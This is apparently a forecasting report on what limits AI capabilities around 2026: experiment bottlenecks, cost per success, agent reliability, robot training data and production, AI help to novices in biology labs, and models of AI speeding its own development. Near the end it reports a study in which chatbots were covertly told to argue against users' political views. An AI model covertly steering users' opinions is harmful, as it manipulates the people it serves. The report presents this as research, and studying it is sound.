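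Genewein and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it depends on whether AI needs such concepts. Mathematics doesn't require physical tests, and Lean can check new proofs at digital speed. AI research does need experiments, but most of them run on chips, so progress at Anthropic could double in speed without faster physical experiments. These cases show that AI can improve a great deal before it has to discover new physical concepts, but not that it can discover them.

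General relativity also suggests that old observations can support new concepts. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. In 1915 Einstein showed, without a new experiment, that general relativity explained the difference. A well-known test of another prediction, that the Sun bends starlight, had to wait for an eclipse in 1919. AI could make similar progress wherever scientists have already recorded results they can't explain, but it would have to wait for any crucial measurement that nobody has made.

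Progress can remain exponential even where physical tests are unavoidable. Suppose the first improvement cycle takes 12 months of research and three months of physical testing, and AI halves the research time after every cycle. The cycles then take 15, nine, six and 4.5 months, and approach three months. If each cycle doubles performance, growth approaches four doublings a year. Because no cycle can be shorter than its three months of testing, this rules out the runaway acceleration that some people expect from AI improving itself, unless the gain per cycle also grows.

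The argument is strongest for hardware, as Genewein and colleagues note. AI can design a better chip quickly, but someone still has to manufacture it, and a design that needs a new factory may wait four or five years. Software running on existing chips can keep improving in the meantime. If physical testing becomes the main limit on progress in a field, untested AI proposals will pile up, and laboratories that can run more or faster experiments will pull ahead of those that only buy more computing power.

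## When does a capability cost more than it is worth?

In December 2026, cost was more likely to delay the use of an AI capability than to prevent it. The price of a fixed level of performance was falling several-fold a year, so a capability that was ten times too expensive would often become affordable within about 18 months. Costs fall more slowly where people have to check every result, and on long tasks where one mistake spoils the rest.

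Benchmark records can show what AI can do when cost is barely a constraint. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about \$3,000 per task to run its reasoning model o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The result was a useful demonstration for OpenAI, but few customers would pay that much to have a puzzle solved.

### Cost per success

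A buyer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and also for finding out which are which:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{cost of one attempt}+\text{cost of checking it}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Suppose an attempt costs \$20, checking it costs \$10 and a quarter of attempts succeed. The buyer needs four attempts on average, so a success costs \$120. If the price of an attempt falls to \$4, a success still costs \$56, because checking costs as much as before. Even if attempts were free, a success would cost \$40. Doubling the success rate at the original prices would reduce the cost of a success to \$60, nearly as low as with \$4 attempts.

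If a program such as Lean did the checking for almost nothing, the same price cut would reduce the cost per success from \$80 to \$16. Cheap checking therefore helps both in training the model and in using it.

The formula assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and each one it accepts does \$1,000 of damage, the total cost per success rises by \$150, from \$120 to \$270.

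### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attribute a factor of about three per year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

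*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by an average factor of 13 a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about \$0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for \$0.0004 a question, over 700 times less.

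Two other studies track AI companies' posted prices per token, adjusted for model quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that these prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the annual decline at 71%. The table shows how long a buyer would wait at each rate for a capability to become 100 times cheaper.

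| Source | What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token from a model of given quality | 1.7× | 9.0 years |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | A token from a model of given quality | 3.4× | 3.7 years |
| Genewein and colleagues | The computing behind a fixed workload (cautious estimate) | 4× | 3.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score | 5–10× | 2.0–2.9 years |
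| Emberson and Roodman | A given benchmark score | 13× | 1.8 years |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Price per token doesn't reflect the savings when a model needs fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

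Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because Zhu had token counts only from July or August 2026 and applied them to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest at some level of performance.

However, the benchmark studies probably overstate the savings on real work. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. One of Roodman and Bye's readers, Mira, adds that a business also pays for retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expects the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly. In the illustration above, if attempts became 13 times cheaper every year, a success would still cost \$46 after one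 year and just over \$40 after two.

Prices also fall more slowly as a capability ages. Roodman and Bye report that the price of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when the score is first reached, and 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can briefly charge extra for it. A forecaster who extrapolates from those first months will expect the capability to get cheap too soon.

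### When prices rise

A company can charge less for work than the work costs to do. Nils Lehr points out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so their money may explain part of the fall in prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the developers of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their promotional launch prices once customers had adopted the models.

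Chip rents also rose roughly 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. If nothing else changed, a 30% rise would reduce a tenfold yearly price fall to a 7.7-fold one. Zhu's index stopped falling between January and July 2026, when rents were rising, but the study doesn't establish that one caused the other.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) confirms that a dollar still buys more computing power each year, so the rise is more likely due to a shortage than to a new trend. Supply is also shifting towards chips that suit AI agents, which work through many steps with little supervision. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

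### Why the newest abilities cost more

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as older abilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per question. Progress in mathematics and software depended much less on higher spending.

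Buyers can also get a result faster by paying for many attempts at once. At a 25% success rate, 11 parallel attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. At the prices in the illustration, they cost \$330, while trying one at a time until one succeeds costs \$120 on average.

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were getting cheaper relative to people. Ord took a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending and divided the cost by the horizon to get a price for each hour of human work. A human software engineer cost about \$120 an hour, compared with \$40 for o3 and \$0.40 for Grok 4 at their cheapest points.

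Costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4 cost \$13 an hour at the point where its performance began to level off. GPT-5 went from \$13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to \$120 on two-hour tasks. o3 reached \$350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half the time. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising exponentially and that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend.

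Ord considered this only moderate evidence. The chart covered few models, and METR had based its price estimates for OpenAI's newer models on the prices of the expensive o1, so those estimates may have been several times too high.

Dividing the chart's cost figure by the horizon also overstates the cost of a two-hour task. The cost axis shows the spending limit for each task, and a model can finish a typical task for much less. Raising the limit increases the measured horizon partly by letting the model complete a few much longer tasks, so the division assigns the cost of the longest tasks to two-hour work. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's median cost for a successful one- to two-hour task was \$1.29.

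Across successive frontier models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend. Including failures would raise this to about 6% if each cost as much as a success. For software tasks that a computer can grade, AI therefore seemed to be limited mainly by ability rather than cost. The figures are less informative about other work because they leave out the cost of human checking.

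Ord also argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer reasoning, which makes each answer more expensive. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for reasoning on every request. A \$1 billion training run spread over 10 billion requests adds 10 cents to the cost of each, while \$5 worth of reasoning per request adds \$5 however many people use the model.

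Ord also estimated from an OpenAI chart for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that training methods have probably improved a lot since. It accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. A job that costs \$50,000 today would cost \$500 in two years if costs fell tenfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, or \$2,000 if they fell fivefold a year.

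Epoch's reply is convincing for abilities that stop changing, but a buyer who always needs the best model never benefits from falling prices. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both have reason to keep increasing their use of AI. Prices could also fall more slowly if models can't shrink below a certain size without losing their general abilities.

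### Why reliability matters more than price on long tasks

Small errors add up over a long task. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, can't recover from a mistake, and has its work checked once at the end. It succeeds on 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.7% of 500-step tasks. In this invented example, each step costs \$0.20 if the agent does it and \$4 if a person does, and each check costs \$10.

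| Steps | Person | Agent, 99% per step | Same agent, steps 10× cheaper | Agent, 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | \$400 | \$82 | \$33 | \$33 |
| 200 | \$800 | \$373 | \$104 | \$61 |
| 500 | \$2,000 | \$16,700 | \$3,000 | \$181 |

The first agent costs less than a person on tasks of up to about 280 steps. Making each step ten times cheaper raises that limit to about 450 steps. Making the agent ten times more reliable at the original price raises the limit to about 3,000.

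In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) builds a similar model from an agent's half-life, the task length at which half of its attempts succeed. In this model, the cost of a success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's pay for the same task grows linearly. Stakenborg concludes that lower prices alone can't do much to raise the length at which agents become too expensive, and that only a longer half-life can.

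That is too strong, since the tenfold price cut in the example still extends the agent's range by 60%. Real agents also catch some of their own mistakes. With a constant half-life of two hours, an agent would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks, but METR's curve for its original software tasks gives 35%. But buying more attempts may help less than the formula predicts, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

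Buyers can avoid much of the cost by checking the work in stages. If the 500-step task splits into five stages of 100 steps, each with its own \$10 check, the first agent can do it for about \$410 instead of \$16,700. This works only if someone can tell whether unfinished work is on the right track, which is easy for a program with tests for each part but hard for a research project.

A buyer who doesn't check an agent's work needs one that almost never fails. Extending METR's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon about 200 times shorter than the horizon at 50%. A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% could be trusted with only about 12 minutes of unchecked work. The curve is less certain so far from its middle, but it explains how a model can complete week-long projects and still be unsuitable for short jobs where errors are costly.

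### Comparing AI with a wage

A fair comparison uses the same formula for people, whose work also needs checking and sometimes fails. Suppose a person takes 90 minutes on the task in the first illustration, costs the employer \$50 an hour including benefits, needs \$10 of checking and succeeds 95% of the time. A success costs

$$\frac{75+10}{0.95}\approx 89$$

dollars. The AI loses at \$120 and wins at \$56. At the original prices, it would need a success rate of at least 34%. The threshold is the same for a buyer who lets the AI try once and gives its failures to a person.

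A small improvement can therefore change a buyer's decision. A model that goes from 30% to 40% success becomes cheaper than the employee. The threshold also depends on local pay. With a worker who costs \$10 an hour, the same success would cost \$26, and the AI would be too expensive even after the fivefold price cut.

AI agents can look much cheaper than human labor on large projects. AI Transformers' *AI Agents Are Here, But at What Cost?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent \$20,000 on agents that completed a complex engineering project in two weeks, and that a human team would have needed three months. Even one engineer working 500 hours at Ord's rate of \$120 an hour would cost \$60,000. However, one success isn't enough to estimate how often such projects succeed. If only one in four did, each success would cost an average of \$80,000, not counting the cost of checking the work.

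### A commercial stall or a temporary price?

A capability can keep improving without becoming worth its price to most buyers. Suppose a new model can do a job that no earlier model could, at \$2,000 per success, but the job is worth only \$500 to most buyers. Benchmark scores would rise, but almost nobody would use the new ability. If the total cost per success fell fivefold a year, it would reach \$500 in about ten months.

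But checking doesn't get cheaper at that rate, so a forecaster should first divide the cost of checking by the success rate. In the first illustration, this gives \$40 per success. Even if attempts were free, a task worth \$30 would remain uneconomic until the model succeeded more often or checking became cheaper, while a task worth \$60 would become economic once the price of attempts fell far enough.

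Mistaking a high launch price for a lasting limit is the easier error to make, because launch prices are usually the only ones available. The error becomes clear when a smaller model reaches the same result at a fraction of the cost, as GPT-5.6 Luna did. Even if costs fell only fourfold a year, the cautious rate given by Genewein and colleagues, a \$1 billion workload would cost about \$250,000 after six years and just under \$1,000 after ten.

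The AI market showed little sign of a general stall in 2026, even though the most expensive models were already poor value for many tasks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the average price buyers paid per token fell only 17% a year, while the price at fixed quality fell 71%. Buyers seem to have used most of the difference to get better models.

An AI capability can be worth more to some buyers than the wage of a person doing the same work. Software can be copied, so a fix that costs \$50,000 to find is worth paying for if it saves 10,000 companies \$100 each. Speed can be worth more than labour when a factory has stopped or an attack is under way. There is no wage to compare with when nobody can do the work, as with many open problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues' rough figure of \$100 to \$1,000 of computing per mathematical result would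 be low even for problems that people could solve, since a mathematician may spend months on one. If customers keep buying a capability that costs more than the human alternative, the forecaster has probably undervalued it.

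## Robots and laboratory biology: where several limits meet

By December 2026, robots could do useful work in places arranged for them, such as warehouses, but rarely anywhere else. The main limit was a shortage of varied training data, which was easing quickly. In biology, AI models beat experts on written questions in 2025 but gave beginners only modest help with lab work, and many experiments still took as long as before.

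### What robots could do in early 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks for reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks. They counted only robots that act without human control. This excludes most factory robots, which repeat programmed movements.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
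|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking mixed warehouse items, underwater inspection |
| Pilot use | Delivering food, transporting people inside buildings |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits even in the laboratory | Connecting computer cables, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

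Navigation was the most advanced area because small errors rarely matter. A robot can cross a room while 10 cm off course, but it would miss a glass if its reach were off by that much.

Robots were less reliable at more varied work. Roboticists put the reliability of warehouse picking above 99%, and a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. Robots from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, succeeded on 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. They averaged about 52% on a set of difficult tasks that included using a key. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a much higher failure rate from Stanford's AI Index. Such averages depend heavily on which tasks are included, because no robot had yet managed some tasks, such as cooking a complete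 pasta dish.

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That makes up for being 2.5 times slower than a person who works eight hours. The package-sorting robot was four times slower, so it would still get less done in a day. Speed matters less in a home, where the robot can work while everyone is out.

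Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as robots' inability to transfer skills to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations used a robot trained for one task in one setting. Price was less of an obstacle. Rivière and Denain expect a large consumer market for a \$20,000 robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability. Some humanoid robots already cost that little, but none could do the work.

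### Progress since February

Reliability has improved on simple, repeated tasks. In April 2026, the robotics company Generalist reported that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success on tasks where its previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. GEN-1 folded a box in 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models.

These are the company's own results on selected tasks, and Generalist acknowledges that other tasks fell short of 99%. Some runs were also short. GEN-1 packed phones 100 times in a row, but a robot that fails 3% of the time has a 5% chance of doing the same. Its run of 1,800 packed blocks is much stronger evidence, because even a robot that fails 0.2% of the time would rarely pack that many without failing.

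Transfer has improved too. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded laundry on a large two-armed robot without training on any laundry data from that robot. It succeeded about as often as experienced human operators who had folded laundry with a different robot and were using this one for the first time. When told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the model completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step.

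Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that a robot could copy a new task after a single demonstration of three to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task. The tasks were short, such as opening a jar, and 83% is too unreliable for most paid work. But Physical Intelligence had needed up to nine hours of data for most of its harder challenges, so the amount of data needed to teach a robot a simple task may be falling fast.

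Better language models may also help robots. Anthropic tested general-purpose models as supervisors that could reject a robot model's proposed movements. Supervision made the robot model slightly worse overall, but the strongest supervisors helped with tasks the robot model couldn't do alone.

Independent evidence should become easier to get. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began a trial service that lets other companies train its models on their own robots. Those companies' results will test transfer better than the developer's demonstrations.

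### Where the training data comes from

Robots have had far less training data than language models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an estimate that the largest datasets from human-operated robots contain about one year of experience. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a model that handles both.

Recording people is cheaper than operating robots. According to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company had 270,000 hours of data on people and robots handling objects by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. GEN-1's dataset had more than half a million hours. The model's initial training used no robot data, only recordings from people wearing inexpensive devices.

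The data that is easiest to collect also matches the robot least. *Physical AI* cites a study in which an hour of video from head-mounted cameras yielded about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of operating a robot. But video doesn't record forces, and a human hand moves differently from a gripper.

Simulation can also produce demonstrations quickly. Nvidia used it to generate the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours. In a separate study, about 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones on four tasks where the simulation closely matched reality. Simulation has worked best on tasks where the outcome depends on shape and position. Cloth, liquids and food are harder to simulate.

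Developers also use models that generate images or video. The company 1X derives a robot's movements from a model trained to generate video. π0.7 can work towards a generated picture of how the scene should look after each step, but such a picture can't show whether a grip will hold.

### Do robots follow steady scaling curves?

So far they do, within the range that researchers have tested. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video of people using their hands. The error $L$ in predicting hand movements closely followed

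$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$$

where $D$ is the amount of video. The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the errors would then be negative, so the unit is presumably thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data cut the error by about 0.002. On real robots, the average score for completing a task rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

*Motus2* (2026) found a similar straight line between 2,000 and 20,000 hours. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), the success rate on real robots rose with every increase in video, up to 7,831 hours. The training time and robot data stayed the same, so the extra video probably caused the improvement. But each version had only 80 trials, so each success rate has an error of around ten percentage points.

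These linear trends can't continue indefinitely, because the formula from Zheng and colleagues would reach zero error at about 3 million hours and their completion score can't exceed 1. The log-odds of the score rose by about 0.4 with each doubling of the data. At that rate, reaching a score of 0.99 would take nine more doublings, to about 12 million hours. This is only a rough guide because the score gives credit for partial success, but more video alone looks like a slow way to reach high reliability. GEN-1 reached 99% on simpler tasks with far less data, partly because it also learned from its own attempts.

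Robot performance may plateau because the model is too small or the data too uniform, rather than because there is too little data. In Generalist's GEN-0 experiments, models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve. *Physical AI* describes a study in which extra demonstrations in familiar places soon stopped helping, but new places and objects continued to help. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new places.

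Prediction error can also be misleading. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the version of a model with the lowest error did significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often. Zheng and colleagues found that error closely tracked robot performance, but they compared only five dataset sizes. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to success rates on real robots than to smooth error curves.

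Precise work has a different limit. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg in a hole and varied the clearance $P$ between them. The number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate followed

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c}+n$$

where $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants and $c$ is the smallest clearance the system can manage, here 2.35 mm. Their fit implies about 430 demonstrations for 50% success with a clearance of 10 mm, and about 7,300 at 4 mm. For 90% success at 4 mm, it implies nearly 30 million, far more than they tried.

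Collecting more data is therefore nearly useless close to $c$. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered $c$, so the binding limit for precise assembly may be the robot's sensors or the quality of its demonstrations. But not every delicate task needs a new sensor. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of the challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted said that key insertion had seemed to require a sense of force, but the robots managed it with cameras alone.

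### How fast factories could build robots

A capable AI model for controlling robots can be copied in minutes, but each robot has to be built. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
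| Robotic arm | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If robots became useful for most manual work, demand would grow much faster than factories could increase production. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Converting an American car factory could take six to ten months.

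The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. Manufacturers make about 3 million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs six of them. That limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers buy the entire supply. If humanoid production keeps doubling at its current rate, it would reach this limit in about two and a half years. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

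Manufacturers can expand reducer production, which is much less demanding than making computer chips. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people still manage the expansion and robots don't yet do much of the building. At 3 million a year, building a robot for each of a billion workers would take more than 300 years. Robots could therefore match people at most manual work long before there were enough robots to replace many workers.

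Most humanoid robots couldn't yet do enough useful work in 2026 for production to be the binding limit. Production still affects how fast robots learn, because robots in use generate training data. In one experiment described in *Physical AI*, a single robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four robots that pooled their experience took 72.

### Biology: knowledge and design

In biology, AI has advanced furthest in knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models released up to October 2025 with people who have PhDs or similar experience. The experts scored 38% on more than 280 open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 1.6 times as high, or about 61%.

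Models also gave better advice than the experts when an experiment had gone wrong. The experts scored 44% on these troubleshooting questions and the best models about 83%, though the exact lead is uncertain because AI judges graded the answers. In mid-2025, models began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs as well.

The results for design were more mixed. Models could find the DNA sequences that a design required, even when the instructions didn't name them. But they struggled to combine the sequences into a complete design, sometimes putting them in the wrong order. They were limited mainly by their ability to complete many dependent steps without a mistake. Time horizons on software tasks have grown since then, which suggests that this limit has loosened, but that is only indirect evidence about biology.

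A design that looks correct on a computer may still fail in a living cell. The Institute had laboratory staff try some of the experimental plans that models wrote, and the plans were workable.

### What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people with little laboratory experience. This matters because people who want to misuse biology could get the same help. From June to August 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

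The participants attempted five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and working with DNA. The main outcome was whether they completed a core set of three. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about a quarter as high with AI to one 2.6 times as high. The secondary results give more information:

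| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the second reached it. But attendance could depend on whether people had AI, so the second comparison is less reliable than the full randomised one. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Across four of the tasks, a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

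Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks, which was not part of their original plan. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, the results suggest that AI helped modestly, mostly by getting people further into the work.

Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things. Over the eight weeks, the AI users also became less convinced that the models were helping.

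The trial ended more than 15 months before December 2026. In that time, the software time horizon of the leading models grew from about two hours to about a working week. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with sequences and materials, and they may give better advice from photographs, but they can't give a beginner the manual skill that comes from practice. Although the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, it is weak evidence about current ones, and a repeat could show a larger effect.

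### Automated laboratories and the limits of biological data

Automated laboratories avoid the need for skilled manual work. The idea dates back to at least 2009, when Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robotic system that suggested which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes and ran experiments to test its suggestions. Machines now handle many routine measurements, but most can do only the procedures that engineers have set up for them. A general-purpose robot would be more flexible, but the hardest of the five tasks that Zheng and colleagues gave their robot was moving liquid between two tubes with a syringe, which people learn quickly.

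However fast its robots work, an automated laboratory also needs a reliable way to identify what they have made. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days with little human help. Other chemists then disputed its automatic analysis of the products and argued that it had discovered no new materials.

Automation doesn't shorten the experiments themselves, so Amdahl's law still limits how much faster AI can make a whole project. But automation can produce more measurements for AI to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins well largely because biologists had spent 50 years collecting about 170,000 measured structures in a public database. Few other areas of biology have such a large and consistent record. Laboratories often use different methods, so their results can be hard to combine. As with robot data, a large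 dataset can also be less informative than its size suggests. For example, measurements of a million cells from one patient reveal little about differences between people.

Biology also has too many combinations to measure. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. A laboratory that switched off a million pairs a year would need 200 years to test them all in one type of cell. AI can predict which pairs are worth testing, but laboratories still have to check the predictions.

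For biological research, the binding limit in 2026 was therefore the supply of informative measurements and the time they take. Cheaper automated experiments would increase the supply, and early signs that predict later outcomes would shorten the wait. The evidence that these limits are already loosening is weaker than for robots, where several developers have shown that learning a new task takes less data than before. A forecaster should look for laboratories that complete more independently confirmed experiments each year at a lower cost per result.

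## Combining the limits into a forecast for each capability

Most of the limits on AI in December 2026 are slow or expensive to remove, but few look permanent. A capability that stalls before 2030 may therefore start improving again, and a useful forecast estimates when. The forecaster can do this in three steps:

1. Find the binding limit.
2. Estimate when it will loosen.
3. Ask which limit will bind next, and repeat until the end of the forecast period.

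A shortage of varied training data now limits robots. If developers have enough of it by 2028, the next limit is probably the supply of precision reducers, which is currently enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. After that, the limit is the time companies need to build factories. A forecaster who considered only training data would expect millions of robots as soon as developers had enough of it.

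### Why delays don't simply add up

Delays add up when one has to end before the next can begin. Otherwise, the longest delay determines when the capability arrives. Suppose a household robot needs two more years of data collection and three years of factory building. If companies do both at once, the robots arrive after three years. They arrive after five only if investors refuse to pay for factories until the robot works.

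A forecast based on the longest expected delay can still be too optimistic when the dates are uncertain. If a capability needs three things and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029, the chance that all three arrive by then is only 12.5% if they are independent. If all three depend on the same thing, such as new power stations, the chance could be as high as 50%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies similar reasoning to a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development without more chips or human researchers. This requires progress in both capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the research it produces per unit of compute. Progress keeps accelerating only if

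$$\min(r_E, r_C) > 1$$

where $r_E$ and $r_C$ are the returns to research for efficiency and capability. A return above 1 means that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles what that factor allows.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Sustained acceleration depends on the lower return rather than the average, so if the efficiency return were 0.9, progress would eventually slow however quickly capability improved. Both estimates are very uncertain, with efficiency between 0.45 and 2.52. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of them. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could become the binding limit.

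The rate of efficiency progress is the binding limit and also the most useful input to measure. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

### Why capabilities slow down together

All capabilities depend on the same chips, electricity and capital, so forecasts for them tend to be wrong in the same direction. Revenue also links the capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI again. If sales of programming agents fell, AI developers would also have less to spend on mathematics and robotics.

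### Newer evidence on persuasion and event forecasting

AI already persuades people better than human experts do in arranged text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders, including professional canvassers. The models moved people's views about five points further than elite debaters and canvassers did, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

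In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot and instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation.

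Part of the reason is that 40% of the people in the stealth group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about economics. But even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would be 0.057 standard deviations for them, about a sixth of the effect of a full conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

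It is hard to get people to argue with a chatbot at length outside a study. Tadepalli cites a 2026 election campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every million voters targeted, that is 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is hard to check. It is a weak test, because the models did become more persuasive. The limit was people's attention, which is not the main obstacle in fields such as AI research.

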